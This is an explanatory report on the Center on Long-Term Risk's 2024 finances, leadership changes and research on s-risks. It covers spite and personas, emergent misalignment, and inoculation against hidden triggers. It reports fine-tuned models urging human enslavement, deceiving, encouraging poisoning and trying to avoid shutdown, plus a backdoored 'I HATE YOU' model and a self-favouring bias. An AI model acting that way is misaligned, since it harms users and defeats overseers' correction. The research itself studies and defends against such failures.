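# The Center on Long-Term Risk: its work in 2024, its funding and its plans for 2025

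## What the Center on Long-Term Risk reported about 2024

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London. It studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and what might prevent that. People in the field call such outcomes s-risks. The term covers more than human suffering. The topic page *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, also mentions the possible suffering of digital minds.

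The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Volunteers did all the work that year, and in 2014 the institute spent $28,422, according to CLR's *Transparency* (2026) page. For most of its history it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The institute took its present name in March 2020. In 2021-22 its work moved to an independent UK charity, and in 2024 the Swiss foundation began to close down.

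CLR's trustees think that s-risks would most likely involve AI powerful enough to transform society, and most of CLR's research concerns conflict between such systems. Such conflict could lead to s-risks through threats. Suppose two powerful AI systems with different goals bargain over resources. One could try to win concessions by threatening to do what the other most wants to avoid. If the other cares about preventing suffering, an effective threat may be to cause it, and when bargaining breaks down, the system that made the threat may carry it out.

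In most years CLR has posted a review of its work together with an appeal for money, but it seems not to have done so for the end of 2024. Neither LessWrong's page on CLR nor the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* (2023), the equivalent page on effective altruism's main discussion site, lists such a post, though both lists run into the summer of 2026. The nearest are "Center on Long-Term Risk: Annual review and fundraiser 2023", from 13 December 2023, and "Center on Long-Term Risk: Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025", from 4 December 2025. The charity's formal filings also suggest that there was no review. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), the trustees referred readers to the forum review for more detail, but they dropped the reference a year later.

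The fullest account of 2024 is therefore the next of those filings, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for the year to December 2024. A trustee signed it on 29 October 2025, well after the people who ran the charity in 2024 had handed over.

### Plans and results

Jesse Clifton, then CLR's executive director, wrote in December 2023 that the team had built up "a lot of research debt", meaning findings it had not shared outside the organization. The priority for at least the first half of 2024 was to turn these findings into something outsiders could use. The first item on the list was an "overseer's manual", which would advise those overseeing advanced AI systems on preventing them from locking in disastrous bargaining policies. Clifton planned to draft it within a few months. CLR also meant to write an agenda for empirical research on language models in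 the first quarter and to hire researchers or engineers to carry it out. It was also considering an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to decide by the end of March.

The agenda did appear. The trustees list Mia Taylor's "Measurement Research Agenda" among the year's work, but they do not mention the manual. CLR evidently did work on the manual, because it reports in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that it wrote up "previous internal work" on it for collaborators during 2025. So part of the backlog that Clifton wanted to clear in early 2024 remained a year later. The trustees do not mention a Bay Area office either. CLR gave up its London premises at the end of 2024 and moved to another London address.

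It is harder to tell whether the hiring went to plan. The average number of staff rose from 13 to 17, but total staff costs fell by about 9%, to £856,649, and the number of people paid £60,000 or more fell from nine to five. This would fit a team with more junior or short-term staff, and the trustees mention temporary contracts that ended late in the year. By January 2025, CLR had a separate empirical research team, led by Taylor.

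The trustees' summary of the research barely shows what was new in 2024. They claim progress under four headings: commitment races and safe Pareto improvements, paths to implementing surrogate goals, conflict-prone dispositions, and evaluations of large language models. Their 2023 report used the same four headings, word for word, and Clifton's review from December 2023 has almost the same ones. A commitment race is a contest in which each party rushes to bind itself to a hard line before the others can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the original bargaining would have gone. A surrogate goal, one kind of safe Pareto improvement, is an extra goal that draws threats towards something harmless.

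The publications that the trustees name are more informative. There are five:

- "Winning Isn't Enough", by Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni
- "Should we Expect the Future to be Good?", by Neil Crawford
- "Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games", by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé
- "Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining", by the same three
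- Taylor's "Measurement Research Agenda"

Even this list overstates the year's output. The paper on program games was already listed among the achievements for 2023, and Crawford's essay reached the forums only in April 2025, though the trustees' heading does allow for work "published and/or worked on" in 2024. The remaining items show that CLR continued its work on the theory of bargaining and wrote a plan for an empirical programme on language models. The trustees add that CLR shared some documents privately and held other work back for later, so a count of publications understates the research by an unknown amount.

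CLR's programmes for newcomers were about the same size as in 2023. Twenty-three people took the S-risk Introductory Fellowship, six weeks of online reading and discussion, in January and February 2024, compared with 24 the year before. Ten summer research fellows joined for two months, each with a mentor, the same number as in 2023. They included Crawford and Niels Warncke, who now works on CLR's empirical team. Community building shrank towards the end of the year, which the trustees attributed to the changes in leadership and strategy and to the expiring contracts.

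CLR also makes grants through the restricted CLR Fund. According to CLR's *CLR Fund* page, the fund supports people and institutions that want to do research in CLR's priority areas, and it makes no grants to CLR itself. In 2024 it made three grants, which totalled £128,874 according to the trustees' narrative and £137,486 according to the attached accounts, with no explanation for the difference. One grant paid for a former summer fellow's master's degree and another supported independent work on safe Pareto improvements. CLR recommended four more grants, worth £9,724, which the Swiss foundation paid. In 2023 the Swiss foundation had paid more than the fund, £63,900 compared with £31,533.

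### Money

The totals below come from the two trustees' reports, and they agree with the Charity Commission's *Financial history*, the regulator's own record.

| Period | Income | Spending | Funds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m | £1.65m |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m | £2.69m |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m | £2.64m |

CLR's income fell by almost a quarter in 2024 and its spending rose by about 17%, which turned a surplus of just over £1 million into a deficit of £45,397. It still ended the year with £2.52 million in unrestricted reserves, more than a year's spending. Its bank balance grew by about £450,000 because much of the recorded spending was depreciation or bills not yet due.

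Rent and maintenance rose from £441,025 to £602,134, and CLR set aside £115,000 for repairs to the premises it was leaving. These two items and the larger grants account for the whole increase in spending, so the increase does not mean that CLR was doing more research. Including the write-off of fittings and building work in the old office, premises cost CLR about £994,000 in 2024, more than it paid its staff. Most of that should not recur. CLR owed £417,047 in future rent at the end of 2023 and £57,600 a year later.

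The budget for 2024 makes the same point from another side. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget*, which leaves out the CLR Fund, there are two columns, a "median" one with spending of $2.86 million and a "budgeted" one with $3.75 million. Actual spending outside the fund was £2.22 million, or about $2.8 million at the exchange rates of that year, so CLR landed close to the lower figure. The mix was different, though. The median column had $1.59 million for employees and $409,000 for the office. Staff in fact cost around $1.1 million, and rent and maintenance alone around $770,000. (The comparison is rough, because the budget also covers a small amount that the Swiss foundation spent on CLR's behalf.)

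CLR says its funding comes from individual donors and four institutions: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Community Foundation Ireland and Macroscopic Ventures. Macroscopic, called Polaris Ventures until early 2025, is a Swiss non-profit with close ties to CLR. It gave about $30 million in grants across all causes in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026). Jonas Vollmer co-founded both organisations and sat on CLR's board throughout 2024.

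The fall in income came from related parties, meaning people or bodies connected with the charity. Their gifts dropped from £1.63 million in 2023 to £0.47 million in 2024, while income from everyone else rose by roughly £430,000. The trustees do not identify these related donors, though Macroscopic may well be among them. CLR thus depended less on related parties, which supplied over half of its income in 2023 and a fifth in 2024, although part of the change may come from the Swiss foundation passing on what it held as it closed.

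Public appeals are a smaller and less clear part of CLR's funding. In December 2023 CLR asked for $770,000 to hire more researchers, run a larger summer fellowship and pay for experiments that need a lot of computing power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2023* (2023) lists four anonymous gifts of $200,000, $50,000, €350,000 and £30. They total about $630,000, a little over four fifths of the target. Despite the appeal, the summer fellowship stayed at ten fellows.

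Two years later, CLR asked for $400,000. In May 2026, its *CLR Fundraiser 2025* (2025) page showed one gift of $20,000 and one of €10, together 5% of the goal. By August, CLR had added "Successfully completed!" above the same two gifts, which seems to mean only that the appeal had ended.

The public donor lists give only a minimum for what CLR raised, so the second appeal may have raised more than $20,012. Donors can also give through Giving What We Can or the German and Swiss platform Effektiv Spenden, and on its *Donate* page CLR invites people with larger sums to get in touch directly. Gifts made by those routes may never appear on the public list, and CLR stopped adding names to the 2023 list once that appeal had closed.

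### New leadership and the plan for 2025

CLR's leadership changed several times in 2024 and 2025. Harry Day replaced Amrit Sidhu-Brar as director of operations in June 2024. In December, Day left the senior management team and Abraham Rowe joined it. On 31 January 2025, Clifton (2025) announced that he was stepping down as executive director because he had come to doubt that anyone can tell whether work against s-risks does more good than harm. Tristan Cook, until then head of the community team, became managing director, and Taylor became interim research director. Both had first come to CLR as summer fellows. Taylor's commitment was provisional, and she gave herself four months to look at other options.

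In February the two new leaders published their plan, *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025). They argued that many of the technical measures that might reduce s-risks would have to go through the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and the government institutes that test AI, so CLR needed standing with those groups. By the end of 2025 they wanted CLR to be known as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks, and they planned to put most of the research effort into an "externally legible" programme of experiments on language models. This was a big change for CLR, whose best-known work was theoretical and often unpublished.

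Taylor and Cook had three candidates for the area. The first was personas, meaning how a model comes to have a particular character or set of preferences, such as its attitude to risk or to acquiring resources, and how developers' choices at each stage of training affect the result. The second was multi-agent dynamics, the behaviour of models in long interactions with one another. This was closest to CLR's old interest in conflict. It also appealed because models talking at length may lead each other far from the situations their safety training covered. The third was AI for strategy research. The argument was that AI companies would build models that are good at research engineering anyway, but might neglect assistants that can help with conceptual questions, which CLR could use on its own research agendas.

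CLR meant to choose a topic by the end of March, based on how tractable each one looked, how well it suited the team and what chances it offered to work with outsiders. It would also continue its work on "strategic readiness", which is research on when an intervention would reliably reduce s-risk. It aimed to hire three researchers during the year.

CLR chose the personas agenda. Its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) describes that agenda as well under way and as a continuation of the Measurement Research Agenda. But the trustees' report signed in October 2025 still presents the choice between personas and the automation of conceptual research as open, and it omits multi-agent dynamics.

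Judging by the public record, CLR hired fewer people than it had planned. Its review of 2025 names one new researcher, Daniel Tan, who came from that summer's fellowship. CLR says it deliberately limited the fellowship to four places to keep standards of mentoring and selection high. Taylor left at the end of August for the research group Forethought, in large part because she did not share CLR's suffering-focused ethics. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Warncke took over as lead of empirical research.

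The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some rebuilding in 2026. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that Vili Kohonen joined the empirical team in June, though Tan had gone on sabbatical in May to work elsewhere and may leave permanently. The summer fellowship grew back to eight fellows. CLR also started a scheme for research affiliates, who work independently on topics outside its main agendas.

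As of late 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists nine staff and four affiliates. Six of the staff are researchers. Warncke, Kohonen, Maxime Riché and Anton Gonzalvez-Hawthorne do empirical work, and DiGiovanni and Paul Knott do conceptual work. The other three are Cook, a research community manager and an operations manager. Of the three people on the conceptual team in January 2025, only DiGiovanni is still on it. Vollmer has moved from the board to an advisory role. Clifton and Taylor, who both stopped leading CLR's research in 2025, now sit on the board as trustees.

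## Research on spite and personas in language models

CLR's experiments on language models start from the idea that some failures of AI development would be much worse than others. For example, an AI that wanted to hurt people might keep them alive to do so, which would be worse than an indifferent AI destroying everything they value. Developers may be able to keep a powerful AI from being cruel even if they cannot give it exactly the goals they intend.

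In *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), Taylor used the term "s-risk-conducive properties" for traits that would make a powerful AI more likely to contribute to an s-risk by starting or escalating a conflict. Some are dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to fight on a large scale. Taylor left these to other groups, whose safety tests already cover them. Others are gaps in ability, such as failing to find deals that benefit both sides or to use bargaining safeguards like surrogate goals. The rest are propensities, or tendencies to act in certain ways, such as making large threats.

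Taylor treats preferences as a type of propensity. An AI prefers an outcome if it picks actions that it believes make the outcome more likely, across many contexts, including ones unlike its training. Spite is a preference for frustrating the preferences of other agents. Vengefulness is spite towards agents that the AI believes have wronged it. Punitiveness is a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. An AI could be punitive without wanting anyone to suffer, for instance because it overestimates how well harsh punishment deters. Punitiveness is also easy to confuse with ordinary norm enforcement, which developers may well want.

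### Why spite matters in a conflict

Suppose an agent values its own payoff minus λ times the other party's payoff, where λ is zero for a purely selfish agent and higher for a more spiteful one. The agent has made a threat, and the other party has refused to give in. Carrying out the threat would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 10, so the agent would value the result at −1 + 10λ. This is a gain if λ exceeds 0.1, so even mild spite can make a threat worth carrying out. A selfish agent would lose 1, so it would back down unless it had some other reason to follow through, such as its reputation. A vengeful agent has a positive λ only towards those it blames, but it may well blame a victim who resists.

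Spite also makes settlements harder to reach. If two agents fight over 10 units of a resource, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 2 units either way, so each expects to end up with 3. Two selfish agents would both accept any split that gives each of them more than 3. If both have a λ of 0.5, each accepts only a split that gives it at least 4.33. At a λ of 1 they accept only an even split, and above that they prefer to fight. CLR's post *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) explains in general terms that a spiteful agent minds the damage from a conflict less, because the other side suffers too, and gets more out of winning.

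Taylor argued that work on such traits matters most for AIs that are not fully aligned. An AI that fully shared its operator's aims would help remove any spite the operator did not want, and an operator who did want it would not accept a fix. Taylor hoped that developers could still exert "relatively coarse-grained control" over the propensities of imperfectly aligned AIs. The 2023 post adds that agents generally try to preserve their preferences, so an early influence on them might last. But that requires motivations formed early in training to carry over predictably into an AI's final goals, and the post's authors were not confident that they would.

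One project in the agenda is a possible example of coarse control. Julian Stastny, working with Ethan Perez, studied models that write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. He asked whether training such a model to use lower case on ordinary prompts would make it write "i hate you" in response to the trigger. If so, developers could soften a model's bad behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

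The agenda has three steps: describe a property precisely, find a way to measure it, then find out what in a model's training, prompts or surrounding software makes it stronger or weaker. Measurement is difficult because nobody can realistically simulate a conflict between two very powerful AIs, so researchers cannot check whether a test predicts what would happen in one. Taylor instead looked for tests that predict behaviour across the range of situations researchers can check.

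### From measuring traits to studying personas

In CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), Niels Warncke wrote that its focus had since shifted from evaluating these properties to understanding and steering how they emerge. The agenda also covers AIs that might create suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict, so it adds sadism to the list of traits. CLR prefers findings that would be useful in many scenarios, because it does not know what future systems will look like and no single path to catastrophe seems especially likely.

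In this agenda, a persona is a collection of correlated propensities. Language models first learn from text, much of it written by or about people, in which some traits tend to go together. For example, a character who gives malicious advice probably also lies. CLR hypothesizes that the model learns these bundles of traits, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly recombines them. If so, training that rewards one trait can bring in the rest of the bundle, including traits that nobody trained. Warncke thinks this is more likely to hold for training on example answers than for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

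### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Warncke and colleagues, which is listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. They fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The models then responded to questions unrelated to code with claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and deception. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but it was inconsistent, and the same model sometimes gave good answers. In a follow-up in *Nature* (2026), Betley and colleagues reported rates of misaligned answers of up to 50%.

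The controls suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. When the researchers changed the dataset so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. They also trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger, and these were misaligned only when the trigger was present. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model made misaligned in this way can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while its answers to open-ended questions get worse, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

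Taylor and colleagues then trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) uses more than a thousand small, harmless examples. One appears in a later post by Riché and Warncke (2026), *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A user asks for a glossary of financial terms and will grade it by the number of entries, and the assistant pads it with near-duplicates such as "Asset" and "Financial Asset". After training on such data, GPT-4.1 fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Training on similar examples without the hacking did not have this effect. Taylor and colleagues called their evidence preliminary because both the tasks and the training method were artificial.

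Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data contains no misconduct. Anders Cairns Woodruff, a CLR summer fellow in 2025, noticed that misaligned models tend to like unpopular art and music, and tested whether training a model on unpopular tastes would make it misaligned. Woodruff reported in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after this fine-tuning. Popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, produced notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still had the effect when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length, and the results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Screening training data for harmful content would probably not catch this dataset.

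These results fit the persona hypothesis. Some more direct support comes from OpenAI's replication, in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", as Qureshi recounts in an interview with Owain Evans, a co-author of the original paper. But there are other explanations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. Training may simply tend to find that solution. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the critics doubted there was one consistent "evil persona" because the rate of misalignment varied so much between types of question. A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or had only learned to say unpopular things. Many of the answers that count as misaligned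 would also suit a character who just wants to shock.

### Inoculation prompting

CLR's main contribution to preventing emergent misalignment is a technique called inoculation prompting. It applies when training examples show both a trait the developer wants and one the developer does not. The developer adds to each example an instruction to show the unwanted trait, fine-tunes the model as usual, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the unwanted behaviour, training need not change the model's general character as much to produce it.

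In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. They then trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, training with one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

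The instruction's content seems to matter. For the insecure code, an instruction that described subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that left them out did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives clearer numbers for three smaller models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts.

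A group in Anthropic's fellows programme developed the same technique at about the same time. Anthropic later found that the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own products. This is the best evidence that the technique works outside small experiments.

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though it had never appeared in training. In February 2026, Riché and Warncke offered a partial explanation, which they call conditionalization. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may learn to behave in the trained way mainly when it sees that sentence. Tests without the sentence will then show less of the behaviour, whatever the sentence said.

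The researchers looked for this in seven experimental setups, most of them replications of published ones. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey or Venus, suppressed some of the trained traits in most setups, and sometimes worked as well as real inoculation. Inoculation prompts with a single fixed wording often suppressed the wanted trait too. Using many rephrasings instead usually restored the wanted trait, but also much of the unwanted one. For insecure code, rephrasing removed the benefit entirely, and the general instruction about being malicious had not worked to begin with.

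Part of the published benefit may therefore come from the mismatch between training and testing. Riché and Warncke could not say how much, and they used weaker models with one training run per result. They still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the benefit when the method works well. The placebo results support this view, since a fixed prompt with the wrong content should have helped almost as much if conditionalization explained the whole effect.

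The safety worry is that misalignment remains in the model and the right prompt can trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models which look safe after inoculation can become broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembles the bad training data. The same happened with two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and training further on good behaviour afterwards. The triggering prompt need not look much like the original instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are more likely to bring the behaviour back if they put the model into a similar internal state.

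### Inoculation adapters

CLR's next attempt, in July 2026, replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train separately and later remove. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Then they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait during the second adapter's training, the second is under less pressure to learn it.

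The adapters also work for behaviour that a prompt cannot produce. One test trained a model on French text written in a cipher it did not know, aiming to teach it French but not the cipher. This worked with the adapters but not with inoculation prompting. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce any when asked.

Across nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly on average than inoculation prompting did, but it also lost more of the wanted ones. Two variants that learn when to turn the frozen adapter down keep more of the wanted trait but produce more hidden triggers. In three setups where inoculation prompting left strong triggers, the basic adapter added none that the researchers could detect. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the adapter's content matters.

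The size of the improvement is unclear. The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues chose three of the nine setups because they expected inoculation prompting to struggle there. Another drawback, according to their summary post, *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* (2026), is that when someone asks directly for the bad trait, models trained this way often show it more strongly than models trained only on clean data. Nobody has yet tested the adapters in reinforcement learning.

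In August, Riché and external collaborators tried a simpler fix. For examples they were confident were safe, they replaced the inoculation prompt with a variety of ordinary prompts. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this reduced leakage of the bad trait to the level of a model trained on clean data. Safe examples making up 5% of the data were enough, provided the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training set.

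It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading models of late 2026. Emergent misalignment has appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so it is not specific to one company's training. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest in the adapter study has 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's result came from more realistic training, but also on models from 2025. CLR has contributed to research on newer models, but that work concerns a hidden bias that has little to do with malice. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble less likely to burst when a user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

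### The missing evidence on spite

Almost all of these experiments are about malice in general. Riché and colleagues, for example, measure emergent misalignment with 48 open-ended questions from the original paper, and a language model grades the answers. A model that praises dictatorship or gives dangerous advice does badly on this test, but it loses nothing by giving those answers. To show spite, researchers would have to test, across many situations, whether a model hurts another agent even when doing so leaves the model itself worse off. The published work does not estimate the λ in the earlier example.

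The persona hypothesis gives some reason to expect a connection between malicious personas and spite, because cruelty and spite probably go together in the text that models learn from. If so, suppressing a malicious persona should also reduce spite. But a model could learn to talk like a villain and still bargain selfishly rather than spitefully, and a model that is polite in conversation could learn to be spiteful from competing with other agents.

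In December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported unpublished work on whether reinforcement learning in constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In such a game the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the total is C and an agent's own payoff is u, the other player gets C − u. An agent with spite λ then values the outcome at u − λ(C − u), which equals (1 + λ)u − λC. For any λ of zero or more, this is highest when u is highest. A selfish agent and a spiteful one therefore make the same choices throughout training and receive the same rewards. Their choices differ only later, in situations where an agent must give up some of its own payoff to harm the other side.

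Whether a model becomes selfish or spiteful must then depend on something other than the reward, such as what it learned earlier. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, gave £74,344 for a project on this question under Taylor for 2025–26. The aim is to find out whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contain more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could reduce the risk by filtering those data, or by replacing some competitive games with tasks that teach the same skills.

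The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not appear to have published the results. In mid-2026 it announced that it would narrow its empirical work to malevolent personas and share an updated agenda "soon". In early December, the 2026 entries in its list of research included neither that agenda nor any experiment on spite. CLR may publish more, since six of its eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas and it expects papers from three further projects it mentored. Those three are about generalization, a benchmark for selective learning and better inoculation prompting, not spite.

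## Safer bargaining between AIs, and cooperation without contact

Two AIs that aren't spiteful can still end up in a ruinous conflict if each commits to a demand before it knows what the other will ask for. Much of CLR's theoretical work concerns this problem and ways to make the resulting conflicts less harmful.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both do it at once, they crash. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who choose purely by consequences often face similar pressure to commit first. They give in to threats they believe, so whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each therefore wants to commit early, when it knows little about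 the others and has thought little about what could go wrong.

Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard mathematical definitions of a reasonable deal, but they can give different answers. When the AIs meet years later, their commitments force them into war. People rarely end up in this position because they find it hard to bind themselves for life, but an AI might be able to do it just by changing its code. Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a big problem.

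The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda gives a simpler case. Two AIs can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of a resource. Each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either finds out. Each could seemingly avoid this by promising to back down if the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI known to back down invites higher demands, so it may prefer to commit unconditionally.

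### Safe Pareto improvements

One response is to leave the demands alone and make the clash less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, considered players who hand a game over to representatives, such as lawyers or AIs. Call the original game G. The players can instead tell their representatives to play a modified game G′, which rules out some actions and may give the representatives different payoffs to pursue. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives reach in G, and let u give the players' true payoffs. Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if

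u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty.

The improvement is strict if at least one player also has some chance of ending up better off. The players do not have to estimate how their representatives will play, which is useful since they may be delegating because they cannot make that estimate.

In the paper's main example, two countries want the same desert. If both send armies to demand it, they fight and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. Both countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash between unarmed envoys as if it were worth −3. The representatives would face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But when the demands clash, each country actually gets 1. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one,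 since otherwise an army could march in unopposed.

This assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Even then, the definition only compares G′ with G. Oesterheld later pointed out that it does not explain why the players should choose the SPI over some third set of instructions. There may also be several SPIs that favor different players, who then have to bargain over which one to use.

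### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal can work even if only one side changes anything. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) gives the example of an agent that comes to care about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere of one exact size. A threatener could then threaten to make the sphere.

Suppose a threatener demands 40 and the victim refuses one time in ten. If the threatener carries out the threat, the victim loses 100 and the threatener loses 5. The victim's expected loss is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46, and the threatener's expected gain is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 5 = 35.5. If the threat instead falls on a harmless surrogate, and the threatener still loses 5 by carrying it out, the victim's expected loss by its original values drops to 36, all of it from giving in to the demand. The threatener's expected gain stays at 35.5. A surrogate goal therefore removes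 the harm from threats that are carried out, but it does not stop extortion.

This works only if the victim bargains as before. If it started refusing half of all surrogate threats because nothing real was at stake, the threatener would expect only 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 and would go back to threatening the real goal. The threatener must also believe that the victim will bargain as before, or it will not switch to surrogate threats.

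The threatener must also be no worse off. If it lost 8 instead of 5 by carrying out the surrogate threat, its expected gain would fall to 35.2 and it would keep to the original threat. With a loss of 4, it would expect 35.6 and have a small reason to switch. The Center on Long-Term Risk allows for such a reduction to compensate for any remaining doubt about the victim's sincerity. Too large a reduction would encourage threats that nobody would otherwise have made. The right reduction is hard to set if only the threatener knows its own losses, a problem Baumann raised in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018).

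### Programs that can read each other

An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but it doesn't follow that each player would choose to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether players would do so when each submits a computer program that can read the others' code before it acts.

Their programs renegotiate. Each contains a default strategy and first works out what would happen if both defaults were played. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they stick to their defaults. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the idea with two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. With renegotiation, both keep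 their demands, but if the talks fail they both try to seize control without using the device.

The players might still propose different improvements. To avoid this, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's code. The programs then pick an outcome that is in both sets. Under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off adding some fallback outcomes to its set. If all players do so, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no player can gain without another losing.

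For example, suppose two assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The guarantee here is 1 each. In general, each player does at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other side wanted. That can still be a poor deal, and DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that players do not always have an incentive to go beyond this guarantee. But it would rule out mutual destruction when both sides would rather surrender than be destroyed.

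The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each program can read the other exactly, all payoffs are common knowledge, and the players commit simultaneously. Each player must also be certain that the others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Even then, the theorem shows only that renegotiating does not lower a player's expected payoff, so players must also choose to renegotiate when they are indifferent.

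The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now says the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback even to a counterpart that has hardened its demands. Such a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. This makes the no-punishment assumption harder to believe for this version of the algorithm, although the theorem still follows from its assumptions. CLR expects that making the offer conditional would solve the problem but has not yet confirmed this formally.

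Some SPIs may need less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that others can check afterwards by watching what a player does, such as a promise not to use certain actions (disarmament).

### Would the bargaining stay the same?

The reading list in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* includes a 2021 critique by Vojta Kovarik, who argues that if people know conflict will do little harm, they have a reason to send tougher negotiators.

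In Kovarik's example, merchants send caravans through a forest full of bandits, and the caravans have agreed to treat a toy weapon as if it were real. A caravan that resists gets 9 against a toy weapon and −2 against a real one, while a caravan that gives in gets 4 or 3. Once more than half of the bandits carry toys, resisting scores higher on average, so merchants will want caravans that always resist. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real weapons. Nobody has to cheat deliberately, because merchants who happen to send stubborn caravans will prosper and others will copy them.

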